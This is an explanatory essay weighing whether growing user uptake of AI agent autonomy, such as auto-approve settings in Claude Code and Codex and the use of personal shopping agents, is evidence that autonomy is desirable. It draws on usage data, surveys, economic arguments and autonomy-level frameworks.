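# Is growing user uptake of agent autonomy evidence that autonomy is desirable?

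## Agent autonomy and the argument from uptake

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, send messages, fill in web forms or spend money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model picks an action, takes in the result and picks the next one until it completes the task or something stops it. Agent autonomy is the extent to which an agent decides and acts without human direction or approval.

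People tend to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience using them. One might infer from this choice that more autonomy is good. Whether that inference is sound matters to the companies that set these products' defaults and to governments deciding how much human approval to require.

### What changes as an agent gains autonomy

A hypothetical freelance photographer connects an agent to her email, her calendar and a payment card. For the first month, the agent uses a permission prompt to ask for her approval before every step. It drafts a reply to a client or finds a train ticket, then waits for her to approve sending or buying it. If she reads the prompt, an error at this stage wastes only a few seconds of her time.

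Then she turns on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, and reads a summary each evening. If the agent accepts a job at half her usual rate, she now finds out after the client has received the acceptance. She can repair some such errors with an apologetic email, but a non-refundable ticket is harder to undo. By the end of the year she has stopped reading the summaries. The agent answers enquiries, moves appointments and pays suppliers, and she checks on it when somebody complains.

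The model and its tools have stayed the same all year, but a human who used to see each action beforehand now sees it some hours later, or perhaps never. Her own job has changed from reading and approving each proposed step to monitoring an agent that is already running, with the ability to stop or correct it, so she has to know when to look. Her clients and suppliers now receive messages that no human has read.

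Autonomy in this sense differs from the range of things an agent can do, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) call "agency" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and treat as separately adjustable. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day with nobody watching. Another agent may have a browser, a code editor and a bank login and still ask before using any of them. The photographer gave her agent more agency by adding her payment card and more autonomy by turning on auto-approve.

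### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades, starting with Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. The table applies their five roles to the photographer's agent.

| Level and user's role | What the user does and controls | The photographer's agent |
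|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on demand | She answers her email, and the agent suggests wording when she asks |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit what the agent does or take it over at any time | She writes to regular clients while the agent drafts quotes for new ones, which she edits |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads; can pause it or request changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent runs the inbox and asks her which kinds of job she wants in June |
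| 4. Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The agent handles all correspondence and stops before a payment |
| 5. Observer | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent runs the bookings, and she can watch it or shut it down |

Two of the names can mislead. The "approver" level, level 4, begins where the agent asks only about exceptions. A user who approves every step is at a lower level, because an agent that can do nothing without permission has low autonomy. "Consultant" means nearly the opposite in an older scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside the newer one. In the older scale, the consultant is the AI, which a human calls on for advice.

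The central claim of Feng and colleagues is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this by describing how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), would work at each level of autonomy. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis herself. At level 5, the agent drafts its own research questions, finds the datasets and delivers a finished report. A very capable agent can therefore consult its user at every turn, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* states that "More autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". It warns that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allows exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that human intervention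 would add errors.

Commercial products already offer this choice. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has one mode that only plans, one that asks before it edits a file and one that edits automatically. But an agent's design does not by itself determine how much autonomy the agent exercises in practice. The photographer's agent is designed to give her more than an observer's role, since at the end of the year she can still turn the permission prompts back on or give it new instructions, but she behaves like an observer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore treats autonomy as depending jointly on the model, which may pause to ask a question, the user, who chooses how to supervise, and the product, which has default settings. A change in any of the three can change the numbers that people cite as uptake.

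### Uptake, preferences and externalities

Uptake is the amount of autonomy people are observed to grant agents. Analysts can measure it by the number of users, the settings they choose, the kinds of task they hand over, or how long an agent runs before a human steps in. These measures can disagree. With the same permissions, an agent will run for longer if a user gives it a bigger job, and for less time if a faster model replaces the old one. For this reason, Anthropic calls the length of Claude Code's working turns an imperfect proxy. Settings reflect users' choices more directly. In Anthropic's data, full auto-approve rises from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among the most experienced. But the product starts everyone on manual approval, so some of the increase may come from people changing the setting to match a preference they already had.

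People's revealed preferences about agents, which an observer infers from what they choose, seem to diverge from their stated preferences, which are inferred from what they say, for instance in a survey. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about 45 tasks that an agent might take on. The answers varied a great deal by task, and respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel than physical or mental health. In their open-ended answers, many favoured what the researchers call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps some involvement, oversight or the last word.

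A study by Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov, described in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, found something similar for advice on health and money. People wanted an AI to lay out the options and leave the choice to them, though they welcomed a recommendation from a human expert. Wiesenfeld and Nov remark that many people nonetheless use agents that make decisions for them. The comparison is loose, because the people surveyed may not be the ones who run agents, and the tasks differ. But designers still have to decide whether to build for the preferences people state or the ones their use of agents suggests.

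Neither kind of preference covers externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the choice. If the photographer's agent promises the same Saturday to two couples, one couple loses their wedding photographer because of a setting they never saw. Externalities can also be welcome, as when a client gets an answer in a minute instead of two days.

### The argument in five steps

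Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, gave a short version of the argument on The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026). He said you can understand people by asking them or by watching them, and that what they do ultimately wins. American voters are in a panic when asked about AI, he said, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI". Andreessen was talking about AI in general and invests in the industry, so his remark illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence about agents. a16z has also published a similar case about social media. 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real* replied that people can hate a thing and still take part in it.

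Applied to agents and written out in full, the argument has five steps. Each can fail in its own way.

1. People grant agents more autonomy over time. This step fails if the counts rise for some other reason, such as longer tasks, a changed default or a different mix of users.
2. So they prefer more autonomy. They may instead be tired of permission prompts, or under orders from an employer, or short of any acceptable alternative.
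3. So more autonomy is good for them. A preference can rest on a mistake about what the agent does, how often it errs or how much time it saves.
4. So more autonomy is good overall. The users may gain while other people bear the costs.
5. So the law should allow it, or leave the level to users. Even if autonomy does more good than harm in total, a limit might remove much of the harm at little cost, and users may not be the right people to decide where the limit goes.

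The last step contains two different conclusions. Allowing a level of autonomy means not banning it, while leaving the level to users means not setting conditions on it either. A government could permit auto-approve for email and still require a human's approval before an agent moves money out of an account. Someone who accepts the first four steps could support that policy or one that leaves the level to users.

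Few real arguments go all the way from growing uptake to the conclusion that autonomy is desirable. Anthropic's study comes closer than most, and it starts from data on agents. Anthropic finds that experienced users auto-approve more, interprets this as trust building steadily, and advises policymakers against requiring humans to approve every action, which "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". But uptake is only part of its case. Anthropic also notes that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they are still watching, and it wants developers to build better ways to monitor agents and intervene. It concludes that mandating particular forms of oversight is premature, which is a much weaker position than saying everything should be left to users.

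It also matters whether someone offers the chain as a proof or as evidence. A proof needs every step to hold without exception. Evidence needs less. In the usual probabilistic sense, an observation U (here, growing uptake) supports a hypothesis D (that autonomy is desirable) if U is more likely when D is true than when D is false:

P(U | D) > P(U | not D)

The support is stronger when the gap between the two probabilities is wider. Suppose the photographer would have turned on auto-approve within a month whether or not it was good for her, because the prompts were tedious. Then the two probabilities are nearly equal, and her decision is almost no evidence about whether autonomy is good for her. If she would have turned it off again after one bad week, her still having it on after a year is rather stronger evidence.

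### Three meanings of "desirable"

"Desirable" can mean that users want something, that it is good for users, or that it is good for everyone it affects. Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the argument concern these meanings in that order. Using the same word for all three can hide the assumptions needed to move from a fact about settings to a verdict about society. The third meaning needs care because a practice can do more good than harm in total and still leave particular people worse off.

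In one experiment, the three diverged in an unexpected direction. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Every participant played once with access to each of three assistants, all running on the same model. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On any turn, players could choose not to use the assistant.

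Users preferred the Advisor, although the more autonomous Delegate appeared to serve them and their trading partners better. When asked which assistant they would use again, 44% chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate. Only access to the Delegate noticeably raised group earnings, by about 8 percentage points of the largest possible gain, compared with earlier groups that had played without AI. Individual players also seemed to do better, by a smaller and less certain margin. Some of the benefit reached people who were not using the assistant at that moment, because trades that players proposed by hand created more value in Delegate games than in the other two kinds of game.

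The result is tentative. The rise in group earnings is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which hurt the assistants whose advice a player still had to read. Points in a chip game are also a far simpler measure of a person's good than any available in ordinary life. Still, the experiment varied autonomy while holding capability fixed, which is not possible with usage data, and a designer who went by popularity would have picked the Advisor. The mismatch between popularity and benefit could easily run the other way in the photographer's case. She likes auto-approve and it saves her an hour a day, but it leaves the couple without a photographer.

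## How much autonomy people grant their agents

The argument from uptake assumes that people grant their agents more autonomy over time. The companies that sell agents hold most of the relevant data, and most of what they have published is about coding. The assumption is broadly right for users of coding agents. Outside coding, millions of people have signed up for personal agents, but very few let them buy anything. A survey of businesses also found that they were moving back towards human approval.

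### Claude Code, October 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources. One was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish and see whether the user had turned off permission prompts. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. The API sample spans thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot join the calls into sessions, so the sample gives only a snapshot of what agents do. The study's findings about users' changing habits come from Claude Code.

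In the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though still in only about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) The two increases are compatible because a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, whereas a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it.

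Anthropic also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The large increase was therefore limited to about one turn in a hundred at most, and a small group of heavy users with big projects may account for most of the long turns. Anthropic still considers the long turns more revealing than the median because they come from the most ambitious uses. It also points out that their length grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch.

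After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in a wider mix of people, and users returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work after weeks of hobby projects. Either change could have shortened the turns without anyone becoming less willing to grant autonomy. Some of the earlier rise could likewise have come from changes in who was using the product and what for.

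Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The customer figures move in a different direction, but they don't contradict the staff figures because they measure something different. They compare novices with veterans and count interruptions per turn, while the staff figures compare one month with another and count interventions per session. Quoting only one set would give a misleading account of how closely people supervise their agents.

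In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Anthropic had its model Claude classify each call, and in manual checks Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

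### Who stays and who leaves

Auto-approval can be more common among experienced users even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because people who don't use it may be more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them turn on auto-approve in the first week and keep it on. The other 80 never turn it on. They find the prompts tiresome, and 50 of them quit. Of the 50 people who remain, 20 use auto-approve, so the share has doubled from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed the setting since the first week.

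The group of users changes along Anthropic's published curve, so the curve cannot separate this effect from a real change of habit. The people at its far end are also unusual. The curve covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Their settings may be a poor guide to what an occasional user would choose after the same number of months.

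The field matters as well as the users. Claude Code is overwhelmingly a tool for software engineering, and software accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls, with no other field above a few percentage points. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, slightly overstates this, because Anthropic sampled actions, and a coding job with hundreds of small file edits counts far more in such a sample than a task an agent completes in three steps. But software is often easier to check than other work, which affects autonomy. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, while checking an agent's legal or medical work may take nearly as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will follow the same path, and its data cover only its own models.

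### Bigger jobs and fewer prompts

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), avoids some of these problems. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and measures autonomy by who made the decisions. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. One instruction from the user led to around 10 actions by the agent, and sometimes more than 100.

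Expertise again went with more delegation. Each instruction from a user whom the model rated an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. The trend held when the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of AI model. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone who has used Claude Code for months, so the result does not depend on the comparison by number of sessions. It does not establish that experts turn off more prompts, though, because they may give clearer instructions that let the agent get further on each one.

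People also gave the agent different work over the months. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. The average session's estimated value, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, rose by 27%. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, where an agent runs without a person in the conversation, though it describes this as a substantial share of activity. Nobody is there to approve the agent's actions, so the study may well leave out some of the most autonomous agents.

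Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the newest figures on permission settings. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This growth is the best direct evidence that users are loosening their settings over time, but it is biased upward because a rule stays in the settings file until the user removes it. The paper also found that 62% of users had at some point either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. That figure has the same bias, since it still counts users who did so once and regretted it.

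Comparisons with later months will be harder because Anthropic began changing a default on 14 August 2026. New sessions on its individual and small-team plans now start in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks agent actions it considers dangerous and the user sees far fewer prompts. People can switch back, and anyone who had fixed a different default kept it. In June, a session without prompts generally meant that somebody had changed a setting, but in September it may reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

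OpenAI's data on its own coding agent, Codex, suggest faster growth. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Many of the new users were not programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that non-developer users have increased 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organisational ones since August 2025, though from a small base, because Codex began as a tool for developers.

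People also gave Codex bigger jobs. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced human eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate these times for a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share would rise somewhat even if the typical request stayed the same size, because people who send more requests are more likely to send a big one. A big job also doesn't necessarily involve much autonomy, since a user can assign a day's work and still approve every step.

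Codex's running time grew unevenly, as it did in Claude Code. Outside OpenAI, the median user still ran Codex only occasionally during the day. At the 99th percentile, daily running time increased by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals over the period studied. Roughly two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once in the week examined.

### Millions of accounts and four taxi rides

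Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can run errands and buy things for their users, both launched in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is very fast growth by the usual measure of adoption.

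*AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb have told investors they get very little business from agents. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries in total, or fewer than two in a million. Even if each of those orders had come from a different Muse account, only about one account in 20,000 would have placed one. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, reported "maybe several hundred orders in total" since agents began placing them. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, described the number that come through Muse and a rival agent, Instinct, as "very non-material".

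DoorDash told investors in August that shopping by agents had made no real difference to its business, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). Two heavily promoted agents launched in September do not seem to have changed that by late October.

Growth rates can give the opposite impression. *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer* (Brodzinski, 2026) notes that the payments company Stripe reported that agents' purchases through its Link service rose 38-fold in one month, but Stripe did not say how many purchases there were. The rise could have been from 10 to 380 or from a million to 38 million.

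The reasons people hold back are less clear. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, pointed out that ordering a ride takes a median of 50 seconds, which leaves an agent very little time to save. Chesky said that most travellers enjoy researching their trips. Neither explanation has much to do with autonomy, because a person might trust an agent completely and still find the app quicker. Brodzinski thinks risk matters more. He argues that people delegate less as the stakes rise, particularly once an agent can spend their money. Even when a ride is cheap, a user who connects a payment card risks more than the fare.

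The totals are also limited evidence. The agents had been available for only about two months, and the totals might miss agents that use ordinary websites. All three companies are also building their own AI tools, so they have some interest in playing down outside agents. Uber's tool fills a grocery basket from a photograph of a shopping list, and Khosrowshahi said the resulting baskets are about twice the average size. Customers may welcome AI help with shopping without wanting an outside agent to do the buying.

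Consumers' answers to a survey by Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, fit this pattern. *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI either make final decisions and act for them or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. For most uses, willingness rose above 50% if people could approve or undo the action. These conditions allow quite different amounts of autonomy, because an agent that needs approval waits for the user, while one whose actions can be undone goes ahead and leaves the user to notice any mistake. Since the figure combines the two conditions, it doesn't show how many people would let an agent act without approval if they could undo the action afterward.

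Account numbers measure adoption, and a person can adopt an agent while granting it almost no autonomy. The photographer from the earlier example would have counted as a user on the day she connected her agent, when it could do nothing without her approval. The public figures for Muse and Dots cover sign-ups and, indirectly, purchases, but nothing in between, such as how many users let the agent send emails the user hasn't read. They therefore don't show that these users grant no autonomy at all, but the evidence strongly suggests that very few let their agents spend money.

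### Employers' choices

Uber reports heavy use of agents by its own engineers but little by its customers. According to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026), weekly requests to agents inside the company grew 9.4 times between February and August 2026, and agents now account for more than 70% of the code changes that Uber's staff submit.

The difference is partly due to the kind of work, since a coding agent can save hours while a taxi-booking agent saves seconds. It also depends on who decides how the agent is used. Uber pays for its engineers' agents, caps session length and routes each task to a model it considers good value, while a customer with a personal agent makes all of those decisions alone. The Codex data from Johnston and colleagues show the same rise from private users to workplaces, with OpenAI's own staff at the top.

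| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among people active on ChatGPT or Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text and code that the two products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a sample week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

OpenAI's staff know the models well and face no limit on how much they use them. Their switch to Codex also coincided with a company campaign that included training sessions and regular feedback. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output was close to zero in January 2026 and about 20% by early April, then rose to roughly 75% within a month. Many of those employees may have liked Codex, but such a fast change during a company campaign is weak evidence of what each would have chosen alone.

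Employers can also set the level of autonomy directly. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Administrators can use the same controls to turn the mode off for everyone. Workplace figures can therefore understate or overstate how much autonomy employees want. They mostly reflect the judgement of managers, who may know more about whether agents are worth the money than about what it is like to supervise one all day.

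Some managers seem to have become more cautious. The technology publication VentureBeat asks companies whether they let agents change production systems, the live software that customers rely on, after automated tests but without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 75% of firms using agents in July 2026 already allowed this or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%, made up of 32% that already allowed it for some low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were building towards it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

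A fall of 19 points in a month is suspiciously large. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of whom worked at firms that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these were self-selected readers and panel members, with a separate group each month. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July), but that probably does not explain the fall, because these people were more permissive than respondents as a whole in both months. Their own figure also dropped, from 88% to 61%. The headline number combines what firms do with what they plan to do, and plans are easy to change. The survey is reasonable evidence that firms' enthusiasm for removing human review is not rising steadily, but two monthly readings cannot establish a lasting decline.

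The first step of the argument therefore holds for a narrower group than "people who use agents". More people are using coding agents and giving them larger jobs, and a growing share of Claude Code users have told it to stop asking about certain commands. But run times have grown mainly among the heaviest users. Personal agents still make almost no purchases relative to the number of people who have signed up, and firms may have become less willing to drop human review. The evidence that people chose to grant more autonomy is strongest for individual programmers who changed their own settings before Anthropic changed the default for them in August 2026.

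## The case that uptake shows autonomy is wanted and useful

The programmers who loosened their own settings could have gone on approving every action. Defenders of the argument from uptake think the programmers' choices deserve more weight than an outsider's opinion of what they need. Economists call this principle consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own choices, rather than the judgement of officials or experts, should decide what is worth having. The strongest case for applying it to agents draws on what users know, what they stand to lose by their choices, what they learn from repeated use and what their time is worth.

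### Why users' choices might be the best guide

Hayek (1945) made the same point about knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that no central planner can run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in scattered pieces among the people who use it. Such facts include which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. They change quickly, and statistics lose them by lumping together cases that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on them.

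The photographer is on the spot in this sense because she knows that one client takes offence at brisk replies and that another books the same session every June on the same terms. She can let the agent handle the second client and write to the first herself. A regulator drafting a rule for "agents that send email" knows neither client, and a rule that required approval for every message would make the photographer spend as much effort on the easy client as on the difficult one.

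Hayek also set limits to the argument. He accepted that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, and that the man on the spot needs some information from elsewhere. In a market, he gets much of it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. An agent's error rate is closer to scientific knowledge than to local knowledge. A developer with data on millions of sessions can estimate it far better than a photographer who has watched 40 bookings, and she has nothing like a price change to alert her if an update makes the agent less reliable. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to trust users about what they want done and how much a mistake would hurt them, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of how likely the mistake is.

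Users' choices also have consequences for them, whereas someone can tell a pollster that AI should always ask first without giving anything up. A user who keeps permission prompts on loses time every day, and one who turns them off accepts some risk. Mark Zuckerberg drew a general conclusion from people's behaviour in spring 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. "People use stuff that's valuable for them," Zuckerberg said. He added that when a designer thinks a use is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right, and that being too prescriptive early on often cuts off value.

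Zuckerberg was talking about AI friends and therapists, and his company earns more when people use its products more. Patel, who called himself fairly libertarian on the subject, replied that people who use TikTok might not say they were happy with the time they spend on it. Agents raise a further difficulty because turning on auto-approve has no immediate downside. The photographer suffers only if something goes wrong later, so her first click takes almost as little commitment as a survey answer.

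Defenders of the argument therefore put more weight on repeated use. Someone who still uses auto-approve after hundreds of sessions has tested it more than a newcomer has. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them many chances to see how it behaves without supervision. If autonomy served them badly, we would expect experienced users to use auto-approve less than beginners do. They use it about twice as much, though part of that difference may reflect which users keep using the tool.

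Chatbots show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of kinds tried is weak evidence because it is a running total that cannot fall, even when someone tries a task once and dislikes the result. The growth in daily messages is more informative because that number can fall, but it measures how much people talk to a chatbot, not how much autonomy they give an agent.

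Repeated use is better evidence that autonomy is useful when users find out about the agent's mistakes. A programmer whose code fails often learns of it within minutes, but a photographer may never hear from the couple who found her agent's reply rude and booked somebody else.

The remaining argument is that needless approvals waste time. Suppose the photographer's agent asks for approval 120 times a day and each prompt takes her 30 seconds, or an hour in total. If she values an hour at $60, each prompt costs her 50 cents. A prompt is worth having when

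q × d × L > c

where q is the probability that the proposed action is wrong, d is the probability that she notices, L is the loss she avoids by stopping it, and c is the cost of the prompt. Say that one routine reply in 1,000 contains a mistake that would cost her $100, and that she would catch half of them. The prompt then saves her an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $100, or 5 cents, and costs ten times as much. Train tickets are different. If one non-refundable $400 ticket in 100 is wrong, a prompt saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $400, or $2, and is well worth 50 cents.

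On these numbers, she should drop the prompts for replies and keep them for tickets. But if she can only auto-approve everything or nothing, she should auto-approve everything. On a day with 119 replies and one ticket, she gains about $53.50 on the replies and loses $1.50 on the ticket. Her choice is good evidence that she had too many prompts, but no evidence that she wants an agent to buy non-refundable tickets without asking.

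### Putting a price on the benefit

Economists often measure welfare by putting a money value on people's choices. One such measure is consumer surplus, the value of a product to its user beyond what she pays. If she would pay up to $60 a month for a service that costs $20, her surplus is $40. Payments reveal very little about the value of a free product, so researchers can look for a user's willingness to accept, the smallest sum she would take to give the product up. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, points out that this sum already accounts for the price. The $20 subscriber would give up the service for $40, because she would also stop paying the $20.

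The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson gave an early estimate of $97 billion for the consumer surplus that Americans got from generative AI in 2024, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year. They called consumer surplus a more direct measure of economic well-being than GDP, which misses most of the value of free services.

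*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. It reports surveys of American users of AI tools in July 2025 and March 2026, with 1,491 and 1,908 usable responses. Each person answered yes or no to whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

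One answer reveals little about one person, since somebody who refuses $20 might settle for $25 or hold out for $2,500. Across the whole sample, though, the answers show how the share of people who accept rises with the offer. The researchers fitted a curve to those shares:

Pr(accept an offer of p dollars) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here ln p is the natural logarithm of the offer, α and β are estimated from the data, and Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The median willingness to accept is the offer that half of users would take. The share of users who would refuse an offer is the share who value the tools at more than that amount, so the researchers calculated the mean value per user by adding up those shares dollar by dollar, from zero to the highest offer of $500.

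| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users in the United States | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. For March 2026, $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 comes to $172.3 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set this against worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion for generative AI in 2025 and conclude that users receive most of the benefit. (In two places they give the 2025 median as $2.27 instead of $3.40. Either way, it more than tripled.)

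The mean is about eleven times the median. Half of users would go without AI for a month for about the price of lunch, while 12% refused even $500. Nguyen interprets the gap as a sign that a small number of users get outsized value. If everyone valued the tools as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The lower figure is a poor estimate of the actual total because it leaves out the larger gains of the people who value AI most.

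The total also depends on the highest offer. Since more than a tenth of people refused $500, raising the limit to $600 would probably have increased the mean by around a tenth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably describe their limit as conservative, but the survey is least precise about the valuations of the people who contribute most to the estimate.

The study fits poorly with the argument that choices are better evidence than survey answers, because its choices were hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues class it as stated-preference research and warn that people may answer differently when no money changes hands. They leave checking the answers against real behaviour to future work. They trust the trend more than the level because they think any bias was probably similar in both surveys. They also do not attempt a full account of welfare, since the estimate leaves out effects on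 people other than the user.

Nguyen gives an updated figure of $183 billion for July 2026, 58% more than a year before. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the growth in those months came from additional users. The average could have fallen without anyone becoming disappointed with AI, if newcomers value the tools less than established users do. Still, a growing number of users isn't necessarily a sign of growing enthusiasm.

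None of these figures measures the value of autonomy. The survey question covered every kind of AI tool, and respondents' most common use, at 83%, was seeking information. Someone might demand $500 to give up a chatbot and still want any agent to ask before it acts. To measure the value of autonomy, researchers would have to ask people how much they would accept to have their permission prompts switched back on for a month. The photographer might want $200 to give up her agent altogether but only $30 to go back to approving what it does, and the $30 is what the extra autonomy is worth to her. The Stanford estimates are good evidence that people benefit greatly from AI tools, and they support the general claim that widely used products tend to be useful, but they do not show how much of that benefit would disappear if agents asked permission more often.

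### What Anthropic concludes from its data

Anthropic's argument about agents draws on results as well as uptake. In late 2025, its own staff intervened less often while their success on the hardest tasks grew. Anthropic concludes that they gave the agent more autonomy and got better outcomes with less need to step in.

Anthropic also compares what users do with what models can do. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could succeed half the time at tasks that take a human nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic calls the difference a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. On this view, a rule that made users approve every action would widen the gap. Anthropic wants policymakers to focus instead on whether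 people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

The staff data support part of this. Staff intervened less as results improved, as one would expect of people responding sensibly to a better tool. If results had got worse, carelessness would be a likely explanation. Some of Anthropic's customer data also support it. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to correct it or supply missing technical context, which is hard to do without following the work. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Removing permission prompts therefore does not necessarily end all contact between the agent and its user.

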